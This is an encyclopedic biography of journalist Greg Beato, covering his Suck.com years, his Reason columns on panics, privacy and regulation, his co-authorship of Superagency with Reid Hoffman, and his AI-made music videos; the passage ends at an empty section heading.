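# Greg Beato: journalist, Reason columnist and co-author of Superagency

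## Greg Beato and the early web magazine Suck.com

Greg Beato is an American journalist who has written about technology and popular culture since the first years of the World Wide Web. In the late 1990s he was a freelance writer in San Francisco who contributed to the satirical web magazine Suck.com and owned a small site called Soundbitten. He has since written for many other publications, including the libertarian magazine Reason, where he is a contributing editor. He and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman wrote *Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future*, an optimistic book about AI that Authors Equity published in January 2025.

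Most published biographies of Beato repeat one short publisher's note. Reason's author page *Greg Beato* also lists Wired, SPIN, the San Francisco Chronicle and Business 2.0 among the dozens of places that have carried his work, but gives no dates. His early career therefore has to be pieced together from colleagues' recollections and the few texts of the time that survive under his name. The richest source is Matt Sharkey's *The Big Fish* (2005), a long history of Suck.com that quotes more than two dozen of its founders, editors, writers and admirers, including Beato.

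### One column a day

Carl Steadman and Joey Anuff started Suck.com in 1995 while working at HotWired, the online arm of Wired, the San Francisco magazine of digital culture. Steadman ran HotWired's production, and Anuff was his assistant. Both thought their employer misunderstood the web. HotWired made people register before they could read anything, so other sites could not usefully link to its pages. Its editors also banned "tertiary links," meaning links to a page that the sentence did not openly refer to. According to Sharkey, Steadman used the server logs to show management how many visitors gave up at the registration page, and HotWired dropped the requirement on August 4, 1995. On August 28 the two men launched Suck.com on a server that Steadman had bought with his credit card and connected to Wired's lines. By Anuff's account, only one colleague knew at first who was behind it.

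Suck published one satirical column each weekday, set in a narrow strip of black text on white. The column ran on the front page, where most sites of the time had a cover or a table of contents. The daily pace was new, and Kevin Kelly, Wired's executive editor, recalled that HotWired's planners had imagined changing its contents perhaps once a month. In 1996, a Los Angeles Times columnist thought the daily change made Suck addictive and admitted to feeling uneasy when the column was still unread at noon.

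Many of Suck's jokes depended on its links. Anuff gave the example of a sentence about a company with a policy against suffocating infants. HotWired could link the words "suffocating infants" only to the policy, while Suck could link them to a rival web columnist's work, an insult that readers would miss if they didn't click. The bylines were jokes too. Anuff signed himself "The Duke of URL" and Steadman "Webster," partly to hide from their employer and partly, Anuff said, because so many underqualified people were using the web to set themselves up as pundits.

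Salon's *A giant sucking sound* (1997), a review of an anthology of the columns published that year, called the arguments "elusive" and the points of view "murky," though it said the metaphors could gather "a hypnotic momentum of their own." Heather Havrilesky, one of the first people the founders hired, described to Sharkey something close to a formula, in which the writer opens with a dependent clause, lets it run on and on, and keeps the tone coy and ironic. She conceded that the result was sometimes impossible to understand.

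Wired bought the site in November 1995 for $30,000 and some HotWired shares. In *Dumb money* (2001), Joab Jackson was bothered by the speed of the sale, because Suck offered "genuine, almost nihilistic loathing" of the hype its founders were now profiting from. Gary Wolf, a former executive editor of HotWired, was kinder about the deal, telling Sharkey that the founders were never going to become millionaires but that it let them give up their day jobs and hire a staff.

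### Working for Suck from outside

The first outside contributor was Greg Knauss, who sent in a rant about a decision his employer had made about its website and was surprised to see it published. The editors needed more outside contributors from May 1996, when they added weekly sections to the daily column. Anuff recalled that the extra pages drew about a fifth of the front page's traffic but cost well over a fifth of the money. At the start of 1997 the editors therefore folded the best of them back into the front page, though the new contributors stayed.

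The main hurdle for freelancers was writing in Suck's voice. Ana Marie Cox, whom Anuff had brought in as executive editor, said she knew right away whether a writer had it, and that those who didn't would never learn it. Contributors wrote under pseudonyms, which several told Sharkey made the work easier. Tom Spurgeon, who had edited a magazine about comics, compared it to putting on a superhero's costume. Terry Colon, the art director, drew four or five pictures for each column. At first he showed writers his sketches, but later there was no time.

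Contributors had to answer every email from a reader, a rule that Steadman made and Cox enforced. Cox's standard was to spend as much time on the reply as the reader had spent on the letter. This could be a lot of work, as when Brian Doherty mocked Canadians for trying to distinguish themselves from Americans and got more than 200 angry messages. The critic Mark Dery valued the correspondence and found it humbling to hear from ten or fifteen people who each knew more than he did about some part of his essay.

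Beato's own columns are hard to identify because Suck's writers used pen names. Insiders knew who was who, but Sharkey attributes no particular column to Beato. Suck's site went offline in December 2018, but the Internet Archive holds copies of the columns, still under their pseudonyms. Digiday reported that a developer named Mark MacDonald used them to start a newsletter that sent out each column again twenty years after it first appeared.

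### What colleagues remembered, and what Beato did

Beato comes up four times in Sharkey's history: once in a remark by Anuff and three times in his own words.

Anuff said Suck stopped being a magazine about the web because the subject had worn thin, the metaphors had gone stale, and some of the newer people had never much cared about it. By contrast, he grouped Beato and Knauss with the "O.G. contributors" (the original ones) as people who "could have written web columns forever."

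Beato said Suck became a different magazine when other people began to write for it and Cox became its editor, because Cox "wasn't nearly as web-centric" as the founders. He said that she and many of the writers, "myself included," came from traditional cultural criticism.

These accounts do not quite match. Anuff put Beato with the web enthusiasts, while Beato put himself with the critics who led the magazine away from the web. It is also unclear when he arrived. Anuff's grouping suggests the first year or so, but Beato's phrase about "other people" starting to write could point to somewhat later, if he meant to include himself. The descriptions of his interests are easier to reconcile than the dates, because a critic used to writing about television and advertising can treat the web as one more medium with habits worth mocking.

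Beato's remark about Filler, Havrilesky's weekly feature, also fits that reading. Filler began as a column of odds and ends and grew into a long comic strip interrupted by text, charts and quizzes, sometimes with thirty pictures in one installment. Beato called it a "weird amalgamation" that no print magazine could have run, because no print editor would give so much space to a single feature. He was interested in how the web had made the form possible.

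Sharkey's sources were speaking in or around 2005, eight or nine years after the events of 1996 and 1997. Cox said she had worked at Suck for three years, but she was hired after the sale of November 1995 and, by Sharkey's account, left around the layoffs of November 1997, which makes two years at most. Either she misremembered or the chronology is wrong, so a passing phrase about who was an original contributor is poor evidence for a date. It is better evidence of Beato's reputation, because Anuff had no obvious reason to flatter him and used his name as shorthand for a type of writer.

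These memories are also quite affectionate. One of the people quoted in Sharkey's article wrote the Reason post, *Suck.com It To Me*, that called it "a definitive history". A blog post by Thompson (2005), *Behind the Suck*, listed Beato among half a dozen notable alumni, alongside Cox and Steadman, but Thompson was sharing a link to Sharkey's article and may have taken Beato's name from it.

### Soundbitten and the case for the soundbite

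A short text from January 1998 is more reliable evidence, because Beato wrote it at the time and under his own name. His site, Soundbitten, ran interviews that consisted of a single question. Sippey (1998), in *Just One Question for Greg Beato*, used the same format to ask him what made the web such a great medium for soundbites.

Beato's answer concerned both audiences and authors. He began with television. A viewer with a remote control can flip through 50 to 200 channels, traditionally giving each one ten seconds. A computer is a far more powerful remote control, with millions of pages to choose from, and a person can keep several open at once with email running alongside. On the web, Beato argued, ten undivided seconds might be "a rare moment of concentration," so a writer who cannot make a point in that time may not make it at all.

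He then said the audience was only partly to blame. Publishing on the web requires no copying or shipping and has no fixed schedule, which wears away the author's patience too. Anyone who can reach the whole world instantly feels an urge to publish something, no matter what. "Why work three years on a novel," he asked, when a few hasty thoughts might bring a response the same day?

The piece is both a joke and an argument. Beato apologized for being unable to answer a question about soundbites incisively, told readers to continue for as long as their attention lasted, and went on for two paragraphs. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and Suck's history supports a fair amount of it. Its editors had just learned that most readers would not click past the front page, and its founders had written their early columns overnight, on coffee, and posted them the same morning. Contributors did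 get responses within the day, and those who insulted Canada got hundreds.

Beato later said the web was the only place with room for something as sprawling as Filler, which became the most popular part of the site. So the medium did not simply reward brevity. Space on a web page cost almost nothing, but attention was scarce, and Havrilesky kept her readers with a series of small pieces, such as a comic strip, then a chart, then a quiz, each taking only a few seconds to read. Filler's success is compatible with what Beato said in 1998, but it supports a more qualified claim.

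The tone of Beato's answer also shows his fascination with the web, though he made no promises about what it would do. He described a technology that changes the people at both ends of it, and he seems to have found the change funny.

### The boom and the end of Suck

Beato told Sharkey that the dot-com years were a "golden age for freelancers," and he stressed that the money was in print as well as online. High-tech magazines such as Business 2.0 and the Industry Standard had large budgets and many pages to fill. His list of credits at Reason supports this recollection, since it includes Business 2.0, and so does Spurgeon, who recalled on his own website that Suck was "a really good freelance gig" that paid well.

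Suck paid its contributors generously, apparently because its owner had forgotten about it. Lycos, a search-engine company, had acquired the site in 1998 along with Wired's other online properties. Tim Cavanaugh, who took over as editor when Anuff left to write a book, noticed that nobody was watching his budget. He had almost no staff and only one column a day to publish, so he gave most of the money to contributors. He even paid for a writer to go to Bangalore and report on the Indian technology industry, though readers hardly responded to the article.

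Suck declined in stages as the dot-com boom ended. The Nasdaq had been falling since March 2000, and that July Suck merged with Feed, another early web magazine, to form Automatic Media, with Lycos as a main investor. In January 2001 the company launched Plastic, a discussion site whose readers supplied the links, and Cavanaugh later called it "the most ill-timed event in the history of man." Advertising dried up, and one salesperson sold no ads. Soon Cavanaugh could not pay freelancers. He uneasily accepted some free work, and in the last weeks he wrote most of the columns himself.

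Suck published its final column, "Gone Fishin'," on June 8, 2001, and announced that it was taking a vacation. Freelancers were losing work elsewhere too. Spurgeon told Sharkey that people had been turning down assignments a year earlier, but then the sources of work disappeared one by one. Several of Suck's editors and writers went on to work for Reason, where Beato also became a regular contributor.

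## Columns and essays for Reason and other publications

The Reason Foundation, a nonprofit, publishes Reason, a libertarian monthly with the slogan "Free Minds and Free Markets." Its writers want the state to leave both business and private behavior alone, so they criticize drug laws as regularly as occupational licensing.

In 2002 Tim Cavanaugh and Nick Gillespie, both Suck veterans, brought Suck's Hit & Run feature, a link-heavy roundup of recent news, to Reason and turned it into a group blog. Several other Suck writers came with them, and the blog kept Suck's sarcasm. The Village Voice ran an article about the "Suck-ification of Reason," and a 2005 Reason post linked to the article. That post names Cavanaugh, Brian Doherty and the cartoonist Peter Bagge as former Suck writers at the magazine, but not Beato.

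Beato plausibly came to Reason the same way. He was certainly writing for it by the spring of 2004, when *To Deprave and Corrupt* (Cavanaugh, 2004) previewed the May cover story, by "G. Beato," on the Justice Department's revived campaign against obscenity. Cavanaugh had been Suck's last editor, and the preview appeared less than three years after Suck closed. It links the two men but doesn't show who commissioned the story.

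### The monthly column

In October 2007 Reason welcomed Beato, already a "frequent contributor," as a contributing editor who would write a monthly column about culture. The magazine's announcement mentions two of his earlier subjects, the Bush administration's war on porn and the cult DVD *The Secret*.

Reason's author page for Beato lists culture pieces on the survival of canned laughter, a championship for supermarket baggers, and celebrity sex tapes as the signature art form of the age. He also wrote about Glenn Beck, Sarah Palin and a fuel tax credit that he thought Congress should abolish. Reason's *Departments* (2014), the contents page for that November, lists his piece on the surprising power of subtitles.

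Beato's column was still running in Reason's May 2015 issue, which lists him among 27 contributing editors. It appears near the back, with a drawing by Terry Colon, who had illustrated Suck. It is unclear when the column stopped. Reason's author page still described Beato as a contributing editor in February 2026, but such descriptions can stay up for years after a writer has moved on. The current staff page lists Bagge as the only contributing editor, but the magazine may have stopped listing the others.

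### Panics and prohibitions

Most of these columns start with something that frightens people or that officials want to restrict. Beato mocks the alarm, gives some history, and argues that people are handling it well enough, or would if the government let them.

His history of home brewing, *Draft Dodgers* (2009), is the clearest case. Prohibition made home brewing a federal crime. After it ended, a 1935 law exempted family winemaking from tax but not family brewing, so home brewers needed a permit and could in theory go to prison for years without one. The Treasury Department reasoned that home brewing might give cover to moonshiners, who could distill liquor from the leftover mash. Federal agents showed little interest in enforcing the rule, but Beato argued that it still did damage. Charlie Papazian, who taught brewing classes in Colorado, recalled that shops kept beer-making supplies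 out of the yellow pages. Another early brewer said that nobody wanted to be the test case.

Congress changed the law in 1978 to let each household brew up to 200 gallons a year tax-free, after an equipment supplier in Rochester, New York, asked his congressman, Barber Conable, for help. Conable didn't drink beer and later forgot that he had sponsored the bill. The country had 44 breweries in 1979 and 1,463 three decades after the change. Papazian, by then president of the small brewers' trade group, estimated that more than 90 percent of the small brewers he talked to had roots in home brewing.

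These numbers don't isolate the effect of the law. By Beato's account, people tired of bland beer were holding classes and forming clubs before 1978, and many states kept their own bans afterward. Some of the growth would probably have come anyway. The shops that would not advertise are better evidence, but they support the narrower claim that a rarely enforced rule can still keep a hobby small.

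Beato also defended freedoms more contentious than home brewing. Some time between the summers of 2009 and 2010, he returned to the subject of his 2004 cover story with "In Defense of Extreme Pornography," which argued, in the words of its subtitle, that the pornographers Janet Romano and Rob Zicari "have no business being in federal prison." He sometimes favored government action. According to Reason's *Departments* (2014), the contents page for July of that year, his column "The DIY Drug Prize" proposed that the federal government offer prize money for "a safer, better high." Requests for federal funding are unusual in a libertarian magazine, but the aim was to give people more freedom to take drugs safely.

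In *Who's Afraid of Subliminal Advertising?*, Beato (2010) discussed a Wall Street Journal report that NBC was putting environmental messages in its shows, a practice the network called "behavior placement." Several media sites found this sinister. Beato pointed out that the executive in charge had been explaining the plan to interviewers since 2007, and he compared the reaction with two older scares. In the 1950s, an adman named James Vicary claimed to have raised snack sales at a movie theater by briefly flashing words on the screen. In the 1970s, the academic Wilson Bryan Key convinced millions of people that magazine ads were full of hidden sexual images.

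Beato mainly argued that this kind of influence works on viewers who are paying attention. Millions of women copied Rachel Green's hairstyle from the sitcom *Friends* because they had noticed it and liked it. If viewers dislike a message, a subtle hint persuades them even less than an ordinary advertisement would.

He made an exception for the government. In the late 1990s the White House drug-policy office made deals worth about $25 million to get anti-drug plots into television series, and most of the people creating the shows didn't know. Beato thought this harmed the government's accountability. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency gave $30,000 to a group that hoped to get shows to depict characters recycling and carrying cloth bags, but the group achieved little beyond placing some posters on sets.

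Beato's argument about attention is weaker than it looks, because a viewer can notice a haircut without knowing whether somebody paid for it to be there, and NBC's critics objected to the hidden motive. Beato conceded that an unbranded cotton bag is harder to recognize as promotion than a Cadillac. He is probably right that a few light-bulb jokes converted no climate skeptics, but he offered no figures.

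### Coding schools and robots

Two columns from the spring of 2015 apply the same reasoning to technology. "Helpful Hackers vs. College Regulators," in the May issue, is about private schools that teach programming in 9 to 12 weeks, some for more than $13,000. Milwaukee's first such school had to postpone its opening and refund its students because a Wisconsin agency required a long application, a $2,000 fee and a $25,000 bond. California's regulator had sent warning letters to at least half a dozen schools, which risked fines of $50,000 and closure, and more than a year later it had licensed none of them.

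The California agency existed largely to stop diploma mills, which sell worthless certificates. Beato replied that coding schools don't sell certificates. Their graduates leave with only their skills, so a school that teaches badly will soon have no successful graduates to advertise. App Academy, one of the San Francisco schools, even let students wait to pay until they had found a job. He granted that official figures on graduation and hiring would have some value, but he thought online reviews already served much of the same purpose.

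The point about incentives is a good one, but the evidence for it came from the schools themselves, which promised hiring rates of 98 or 99 percent and average starting salaries of $105,000 in their marketing. Checking claims like those is an obvious job for a regulator. One of the schools also reportedly accepted fewer than 10 percent of applicants, so its results may partly reflect whom it let in.

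A month earlier, in *Roombas in the Big House?*, Beato had asked what to do when robots break the law. Two Swiss artists had given a shopping bot $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online black market, where it bought ten ecstasy pills, among other things. Beato wondered who had committed the crime if the law doesn't hold the artists responsible.

He found an answer in the work of Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor who had argued in a 2013 book that courts could convict the machine. Hallevy cites corporations as a precedent. They have no feelings or conscience, but courts still find them guilty of crimes, and they have certain rights in return. Flogging a robot would be pointless, but other punishments have rough equivalents. An engineer can reprogram a robot, which is a kind of rehabilitation, or disable it, which, like prison, keeps it from offending again.

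Beato liked this theory because it required neither a ban on new machines nor a new body of law. "Perhaps we're already equipped to handle them," he concluded. Much of the issue took a similar view. Its contents page, *Departments* (2015), lists another column against a federal robotics commission and a cover feature whose author was "not worried" about robots. Beato's conclusion was therefore close to the magazine's own outlook, and it is hard to know how far that outlook shaped his choice of subject.

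The column's opening story supports Beato's case better than Hallevy's theory does. In 1979 a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed a worker, Robert Williams, and a jury later ordered the robot's manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. Existing law was enough to compensate the family without putting the robot on trial. The shopping bot is a harder case, and Beato didn't discuss whether convicting a machine might let its careless owners off too lightly.

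### Memory, records and Google's cars

Beato was much less relaxed about companies that collect personal data. This worry first appears halfway through *The Joys of Brain Scrubbing* (2009), which opens with an experiment on memory. Researchers in Brooklyn had trained rats to avoid a path that gave them electric shocks. After the researchers injected a drug called ZIP into the rats' brains, the rats forgot what they had learned. Beato noticed that people expected such a drug to bring either government mind control or an end to trauma. He wanted to use it on his good memories. If he could forget pizza, or riding a bike across the Golden Gate Bridge at dawn, he could enjoy them again as if for the first time. A husband who forgot his wife would have to win her love again, and might find her habits charming.

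Behind its jokes, the column defends what Beato called "cognitive liberty," a person's right to decide what happens in their own mind. He answered the objection that guilt makes people behave better by arguing that forgetting does too. People who vividly remembered all their lies and harsh words would despair of being good, while those who have forgotten most of them think of themselves as decent and sometimes live up to it. The argument is clever and fairly convincing for the small failings he had in mind. It doesn't address the nastier possibility that someone might wipe another person's memory to hide a crime, which Beato raised near the start of the column but never came back to.

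In the second half of the Reason column, Beato wrote that search engines, social networks, street cameras and cheap public records had made everyone's past permanent. A man who erased a guilty memory would be reminded of it as soon as he searched for his own name. When the gossip site Gawker asked its readers about a young woman wanted for passing bad checks, they sent in topless photos, private messages and links to her old profiles. By the end of the column, erasing one's own memory seems appealing mainly as a way to escape what everyone else remembers.

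In *Google's Driverless Future*, from the June 2013 issue, Beato accepted that self-driving cars might cut accidents by as much as 90 percent and that a blind person could already operate one, but he objected that the cars would send out data about their passengers. People can switch off a phone or leave it at home, but a driverless car sends out data whenever it operates. Location data can also clarify what a search history leaves uncertain. Someone who looks up brain tumors may have a sick relative, but if that person also starts going to the hospital every week, Google can guess the diagnosis. Beato also imagined the company choosing routes that would take passengers past things it wanted them to see.

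Beato had reason to distrust Google, which had recently paid $7 million to settle with 38 states and the District of Columbia over data it had collected from unprotected Wi-Fi networks, and $22.5 million in a case about privacy settings in Apple's browser. He also made the more typically libertarian prediction that safety campaigners would demand a ban on human driving once driverless cars were common. He promised readers "a safe, efficient, and oppressively intrusive ride."

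*Big Brother Behind The Wheel* (2013), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish, quoted the Reason piece's passage about the hospital. Metro Silicon Valley also ran much of the piece's text as *Do We Really Want Computerized Driverless Cars?*

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published a rebuttal titled *Correcting Misconceptions about Autonomous Vehicles*. Robohub's *Correcting misconceptions about autonomous vehicles* (2013) shared it with robotics enthusiasts on May 10. The writer was a libertarian and a fan of the magazine but thought Beato's scenario "rather paranoid." Beato had written that driverless cars were legal in only three states. The rebuttal cited Stanford researcher Bryant Walker Smith, who had concluded that they were probably legal nationwide because no law prohibited them. It also objected to Beato's doubts about a manual mode,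 which more than one jurisdiction already required.

The reply is persuasive on these points but less so on privacy. It argued that users would opt in, that companies would respond to their concerns, and that the real danger was access by the police. But the police can only demand records that a company has kept, and Beato's hospital example depends only on what a list of someone's journeys reveals, not on any bad intentions at Google.

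The driverless car column is less optimistic than Beato's usual work, but perhaps reflects the same values. When he is relaxed about something new, people can generally refuse it. A viewer can ignore NBC's hints, and a student can pick a different school. He feared that drivers would lose that choice, first over their data and eventually over whether to drive at all. Whether a technology leaves people in control of their lives is also a central question in *Superagency*. Still, he didn't hold this worry very firmly. In the robot column of April 2015, he listed drones, privacy and self-driving cars among the anxieties of "the human punditocracy," without mentioning that he had voiced such anxieties himself two years earlier.

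## Writing Superagency with Reid Hoffman

By the time *Superagency* came out, Beato had been writing about technology from outside the industry for more than 25 years, while his co-author, Reid Hoffman, had spent those years building and funding technology companies. Hoffman was part of the group that started PayPal in the late 1990s, and he co-founded LinkedIn, the professional network, in 2002. Microsoft later bought LinkedIn, and Hoffman joined Microsoft's board. He has invested for the venture capital firm Greylock since 2009. Fortune (2025) estimated his wealth at $2.6 billion in the week of the book's release.

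Much of Hoffman's recent business is in AI. In 2015 he was one of the first funders of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and he sat on its board until 2023. He founded Inflection AI, which makes a consumer chatbot, with Mustafa Suleyman in 2022, and also co-founded Manas AI, a drug discovery company. Superagency is optimistic about AI, and Hoffman stood to gain from these businesses if the public came to accept it.

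Hoffman usually writes books with co-authors. He wrote *The Startup of You* with Ben Casnocha, *The Alliance* with Casnocha and Chris Yeh, and *Blitzscaling* with Yeh. *Blitzscaling* is a guide to growing a company very fast, even if that makes it less efficient. Beato was a less obvious partner because he writes for *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, and Hoffman is a prominent Democrat who backed Kamala Harris for president in 2024.

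### How the two came to work together

*Greg Beato on superagency, AI, and the cognitive industrial revolution* (2025), an episode of Hoffman's podcast Possible, came out on January 29, the day after the book. Hoffman discusses his choice of co-author about five minutes in, and a minute later Beato discusses why he wanted to write the book. The podcast's published notes list the times of these segments but not the answers.

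A longer summary on Castbox, a podcast app, mentions Hoffman and Beato's "long-standing partnership." The summary calls Beato "Greg Biano" and turns blitzscaling into "bloodscaling," so software apparently produced it from the audio, and it is poor evidence of how long the two had known each other.

The acknowledgments of an earlier book, *Impromptu*, are better evidence. In them, Hoffman (2023) thanked Beato among 24 people who had offered "advice, feedback, and expertise." Hoffman says he decided to write that book about a month before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the text covers events up to February 2023, so Beato's help probably dates from those few months, about two years before *Superagency*.

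It is harder to tell how much Beato helped, because the names are listed alphabetically by first name. Some of the others worked with Hoffman regularly, including Yeh, *Possible* co-host Aria Finger, and Heather Mack, then head of editorial at Greylock. Beato may have been working with him regularly by then too, or he may have just read a draft and sent comments. It is unclear whether he also worked on Hoffman's essays and speeches. *Superagency* is the only book about AI that credits both men as authors.

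### What Hoffman had already written

*Impromptu* is also useful because it records what Hoffman was arguing about AI before Beato became his co-author. Hoffman had early access to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that followed the first version of ChatGPT, and in July 2022 he tested it by asking how many restaurant inspectors it takes to change a lightbulb. One answer included an inspector to "write a citation for using the wrong wattage." Impressed, Hoffman proposed that he and GPT-4 write a book together. He worried that any book about AI would be out of date before he started it, so he called this one a "travelog" and printed his prompts alongside the model's replies. The cover credits GPT-4, which also wrote its own acknowledgments.

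*Impromptu* already contained much of the case that *Superagency* would make. Hoffman wrote that critics had long seen AI as something companies did to people without asking them, such as through facial recognition or automated decisions on home loans. He thought OpenAI's products changed this by giving millions of people a tool they could choose to use, and he compared the products to the software that made personal computers popular in the 1980s. He wanted AI to amplify "human agency," and he praised OpenAI for releasing its models and learning from how the public used them. The core of *Superagency*'s argument therefore probably came from Hoffman, but some of it may have been Beato's, since he gave unspecified advice on *Impromptu*.

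Hoffman was more open to regulation than Beato had been in Reason, where he mocked licensing rules. "Zero regulation is only possible in a world where there is zero progress," Hoffman wrote, citing traffic lights, which became necessary because of cars. But Beato would readily have agreed with Hoffman's warning against a "legislate-fast-and-break-things mindset" and his hope that the approach to developing AI would stay "future-oriented and democratic."

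Hoffman and Beato also shared a worry about people letting technology make their decisions. Near the end of *Impromptu*, Hoffman imagined a future in which everyone is housed, fed and entertained, but people let AI pick their homes and decide when they should have children. He asked GPT-4 to describe that world in the style of Henry David Thoreau, who wrote about living simply and deliberately, and it produced a lament by someone who had become a machine's pet. Hoffman said he wouldn't consider such a world "a win." Ten years earlier, Beato had objected that driverless cars, though comfortable, might take decisions away from the people using them.

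### Who did what

Little is documented about how Beato and Hoffman divided the work on *Superagency*. A plausible guess is that Beato, the professional writer, did much of the drafting, while Hoffman, who had companies to run and two podcasts to host, supplied the argument and the inside knowledge.

The style of *Superagency* doesn't settle who wrote what. The book draws heavily on the history of how people adopted earlier technologies, and in his columns Beato typically answered a scare with some history. But Hoffman had used the same method in *Impromptu*, which was published under his name with Beato as an adviser. In it, Hoffman pointed out that more than 400 Americans over the age of fifteen hurt themselves in baths and showers every day, a joke that would have fit in one of Beato's columns.

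The best description of the partnership comes from Andrew Keen, who interviewed Beato alone for his podcast, Keen On America. In Keen's summary, Beato acknowledged a tension between Hoffman's entrepreneurial optimism and his own "more measured and practical journalistic perspective." Keen noticed the tension most when he and Beato discussed whether big technology companies deserve trust. The description fits what Beato had written about Google, but the wording is Keen's, and it covers the two men's outlooks, not who wrote which pages.

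Other people often treated the book as Hoffman's. Every, a technology newsletter that had Hoffman as a guest on its podcast, called it "his book" and reported that he wrote it both for anyone curious or skeptical about AI and for the people building it, who he hoped would treat human agency as a design principle. Beato may well have shared those aims, but the newsletter attributed them only to Hoffman.

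### AI tools in the writing

Keen began his notes by joking that, according to Beato, writing with Hoffman "certainly beats co-authoring anything with an AI algorithm." Beato told Keen that he had used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, but mainly as editorial aids rather than replacement writers. He thought writing was the creative field best suited to this kind of collaboration because a writer can improve a text a little at a time.

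Hoffman told NPR that he had used AI to vet the book. It is unclear whether he meant checking its facts or looking for holes in its arguments. The models of the time were better at raising objections than at being reliably right. Hoffman knew about this unreliability and had devoted a chapter of *Impromptu* to it. In that book's introduction, he bet that ChatGPT, if asked for the fifth sentence of the Gettysburg Address, would supply the ninth, because people quote the ninth more often. The models had improved by the time of *Superagency*, but not enough to replace a human fact-checker.

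According to eWeek, Hoffman wrote the book with Beato "and some help from ChatGPT." That matches what the authors said, though it could suggest that the chatbot wrote passages of the text. Beato's account suggests its role was closer to that of an editor's assistant. GPT-4 had played a larger part in *Impromptu*, where readers could see exactly which words came from the model, while readers of *Superagency* have to rely on the authors' description.

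AI played a more obvious part in the audiobook. Voice actor Scott Wallace read the text, and software from Respeecher converted the recording into an imitation of Hoffman's voice. Possible played the introduction a week after Beato's episode. Hoffman and Finger then loaded the same chapter into NotebookLM, a Google program that turns documents into a conversation between two artificial hosts, and let those hosts finish the show.

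### Publication and promotion

Authors Equity released *Superagency* on January 28, 2025, and the Next Big Idea Club's *What Could Possibly Go Right?* published an extract the same day. Simon & Schuster, which also sells the book, advertises it as an "Instant New York Times and USA Today Bestseller." The blurb gives no dates or list positions, so it is weak evidence of how many copies were sold.

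*Superagency* came out eight days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, so interviewers wanted to talk to Hoffman about politics as well as AI. With NPR's Steve Inskeep, he also discussed his support for Harris and his falling out with Elon Musk, whom he had known since their PayPal days. He also gave interviews to the Associated Press and The Guardian.

Beato had a smaller role. He appeared with Hoffman on Possible, where Hoffman, usually the host, was a guest. For almost an hour, the two discussed AI, social media and the book's four attitudes to technology, and Hoffman's AI avatar joined them for a game of "Overrated/Underrated." They also went on KQED, San Francisco's public radio station, to discuss AI and the power of technology billionaires under Trump. The program's headline, *In “SuperAgency,” Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us*, doesn't mention Beato.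 He made these appearances with Hoffman, but Keen interviewed him about the book without Hoffman on his podcast.

### Robots who want to go viral

Beato's next known project was a series of comic music videos. Virginia Postrel described them in her newsletter piece *AI Slop and Human Play*, apparently in 2025, since she mentions the argument over "freeze the rent," a slogan from that year's New York mayoral race. Postrel doesn't mention *Superagency*, but this is very probably the same Greg Beato, because she is a former editor of Reason and the project strongly suits a co-author of that book.

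The videos star two humanoid robots called the Bro-Botz, ChadGPT and Joe Brogan. They mostly want to make dance videos that do well on YouTube, envy the robots of Tesla and Boston Dynamics, and have no interest in becoming superintelligent. In a LinkedIn post that Postrel quoted, Beato said he had been thinking about the characters for a while. He was also responding to complaints about "AI slop," careless machine-made material that was filling the internet, and to the assumption that any use of generative AI makes a work unworthy of attention.

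Beato said he wrote the lyrics for the first video with Claude and the music with Suno, a song generator. He made still images with ChatGPT's help and turned them into eight-second clips with Veo, Google's video model. He joined the clips in Adobe Premiere, an editing program he had never used before, and asked ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, for help whenever he got stuck. The editing took a week. Beato called the results "pretty sloppy" but somewhat entertaining, and hoped his next attempt would have better lip-syncing and "a higher quality of slop!"

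Postrel asked how much of this was Beato's own work. His post had said "Claude and I wrote the lyrics," but she found that he had written them himself, with occasional AI help in finding robot-related words such as "actuator" and checking technical details. He told Keen that he had also used AI lightly in writing *Superagency*. Beato had written for a living for decades, but he relied on AI far more for music and animation, where he lacked the skills.

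Beato and Postrel also discussed why the models helped so little with the jokes. They reasoned that chess and Go have fixed rules and a finite number of moves, but rappers keep changing what words mean. Beato thought it was funny that language was supposed to be the models' strength, but they did not produce "novel language in any reliably compelling way." He added "so far at least," a reasonable caveat because the models were changing quickly.

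There is no sign of another book with Hoffman. In April 2026 Hoffman published an essay called *In Defense of AI Slop*, on a subject Beato had already taken up with his robots. It appeared under Hoffman's name alone, as did the other essays in his newsletter that spring and summer. The shared subject and the single byline are both weak evidence of whether the two still work together, and Beato had advised on *Impromptu* without an author's byline. Beato's present job is unclear, and the Bro-Botz videos are his latest known work.

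## Beato's stated views on AI and its risks

Beato has stated most of his views on AI jointly with Hoffman, in *Superagency*. The main source for his individual views is his 2025 interview with Andrew Keen, but the published notes paraphrase Beato without quoting him.

### From agency to superagency

The book's argument begins with agency, a person's capacity to shape their own life by making choices and acting on them. In *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*, a Fortune interview by Sharon Goldman (2025), Hoffman traced several common fears about AI to the loss of agency. He cited fears that robots will kill people or take their jobs, and that technology companies will take their privacy.

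In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato argue that AI will increase people's agency, and that the gains will reach people who never use it. Jorge Arango's review of the book (2025) quotes their definition, in which superagency arises when "a critical mass of individuals, personally empowered by AI," begin to have effects that compound through society. Beato told Keen that the word doesn't refer to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

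Beato used the car and the smartphone to show Keen how a technology can benefit people who don't use it. A car lets its owner travel farther, but once millions of people have cars, someone who can't drive also gains, because a doctor or a plumber can reach the house quickly. A person without a phone is safer on a street where any passerby can call an ambulance. Hoffman and Beato expect AI to work in the same way, and KQED quoted their claim that it gives people "new superpowers of cognitive mobility." Arango gave the example of using AI to tighten his review, which gave his readers a better one. In *Bidding Farewell To Dystopia*, a Wall Street Journal review, Shaywitz (2025) quotes Hoffman imagining a tutor for every child, "as smart as Leonardo da Vinci and as empathetic as Big Bird."

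Whether such gains add up depends on how the tool is used. A well-taught child becomes a more capable colleague, and everyone around them benefits. A polished job application helps an applicant much less once every rival can produce one, and the employer has more to read. Cars brought benefits to people who never drove, but also noise and danger. Superagency is right that a tool can benefit people who don't use it, but the definition counts only the effects that help.

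### Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

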